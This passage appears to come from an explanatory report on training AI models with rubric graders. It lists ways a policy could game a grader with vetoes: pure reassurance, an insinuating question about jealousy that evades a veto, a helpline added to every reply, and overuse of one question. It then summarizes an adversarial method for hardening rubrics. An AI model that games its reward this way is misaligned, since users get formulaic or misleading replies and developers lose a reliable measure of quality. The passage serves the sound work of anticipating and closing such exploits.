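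A policy could still exploit this grader in several ways. Reply F, which offers only reassurance, triggers neither veto and could gain from the grader's preference for warmth. The policy could avoid the first veto by asking, "Has she always been a little jealous of you?", which suggests jealousy without asserting it. It could add a helpline number to every reply, because that has little downside and protects against a mistaken veto for overlooking danger. It could also overuse what made B good by asking every user in a quarrel what they want the other person to do, even users who have already thought it through.

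The developer could look for some of these exploits before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model writes replies meant to earn full marks despite a serious defect, another confirms that the defect is real, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. Across nine sets of paired replies on subjects such as mathematics, programming, safety and chat, the revised rubrics identified the better reply 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt.

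The attacking model, if used against the combined grader, would search for replies that earn a high rating without triggering a veto. It might well find the question about jealousy, and the developer could then extend the first veto to cover insinuations. The overused question would be harder to find this way, because it is a good reply to this user and becomes a defect only when the policy gives it to everyone.
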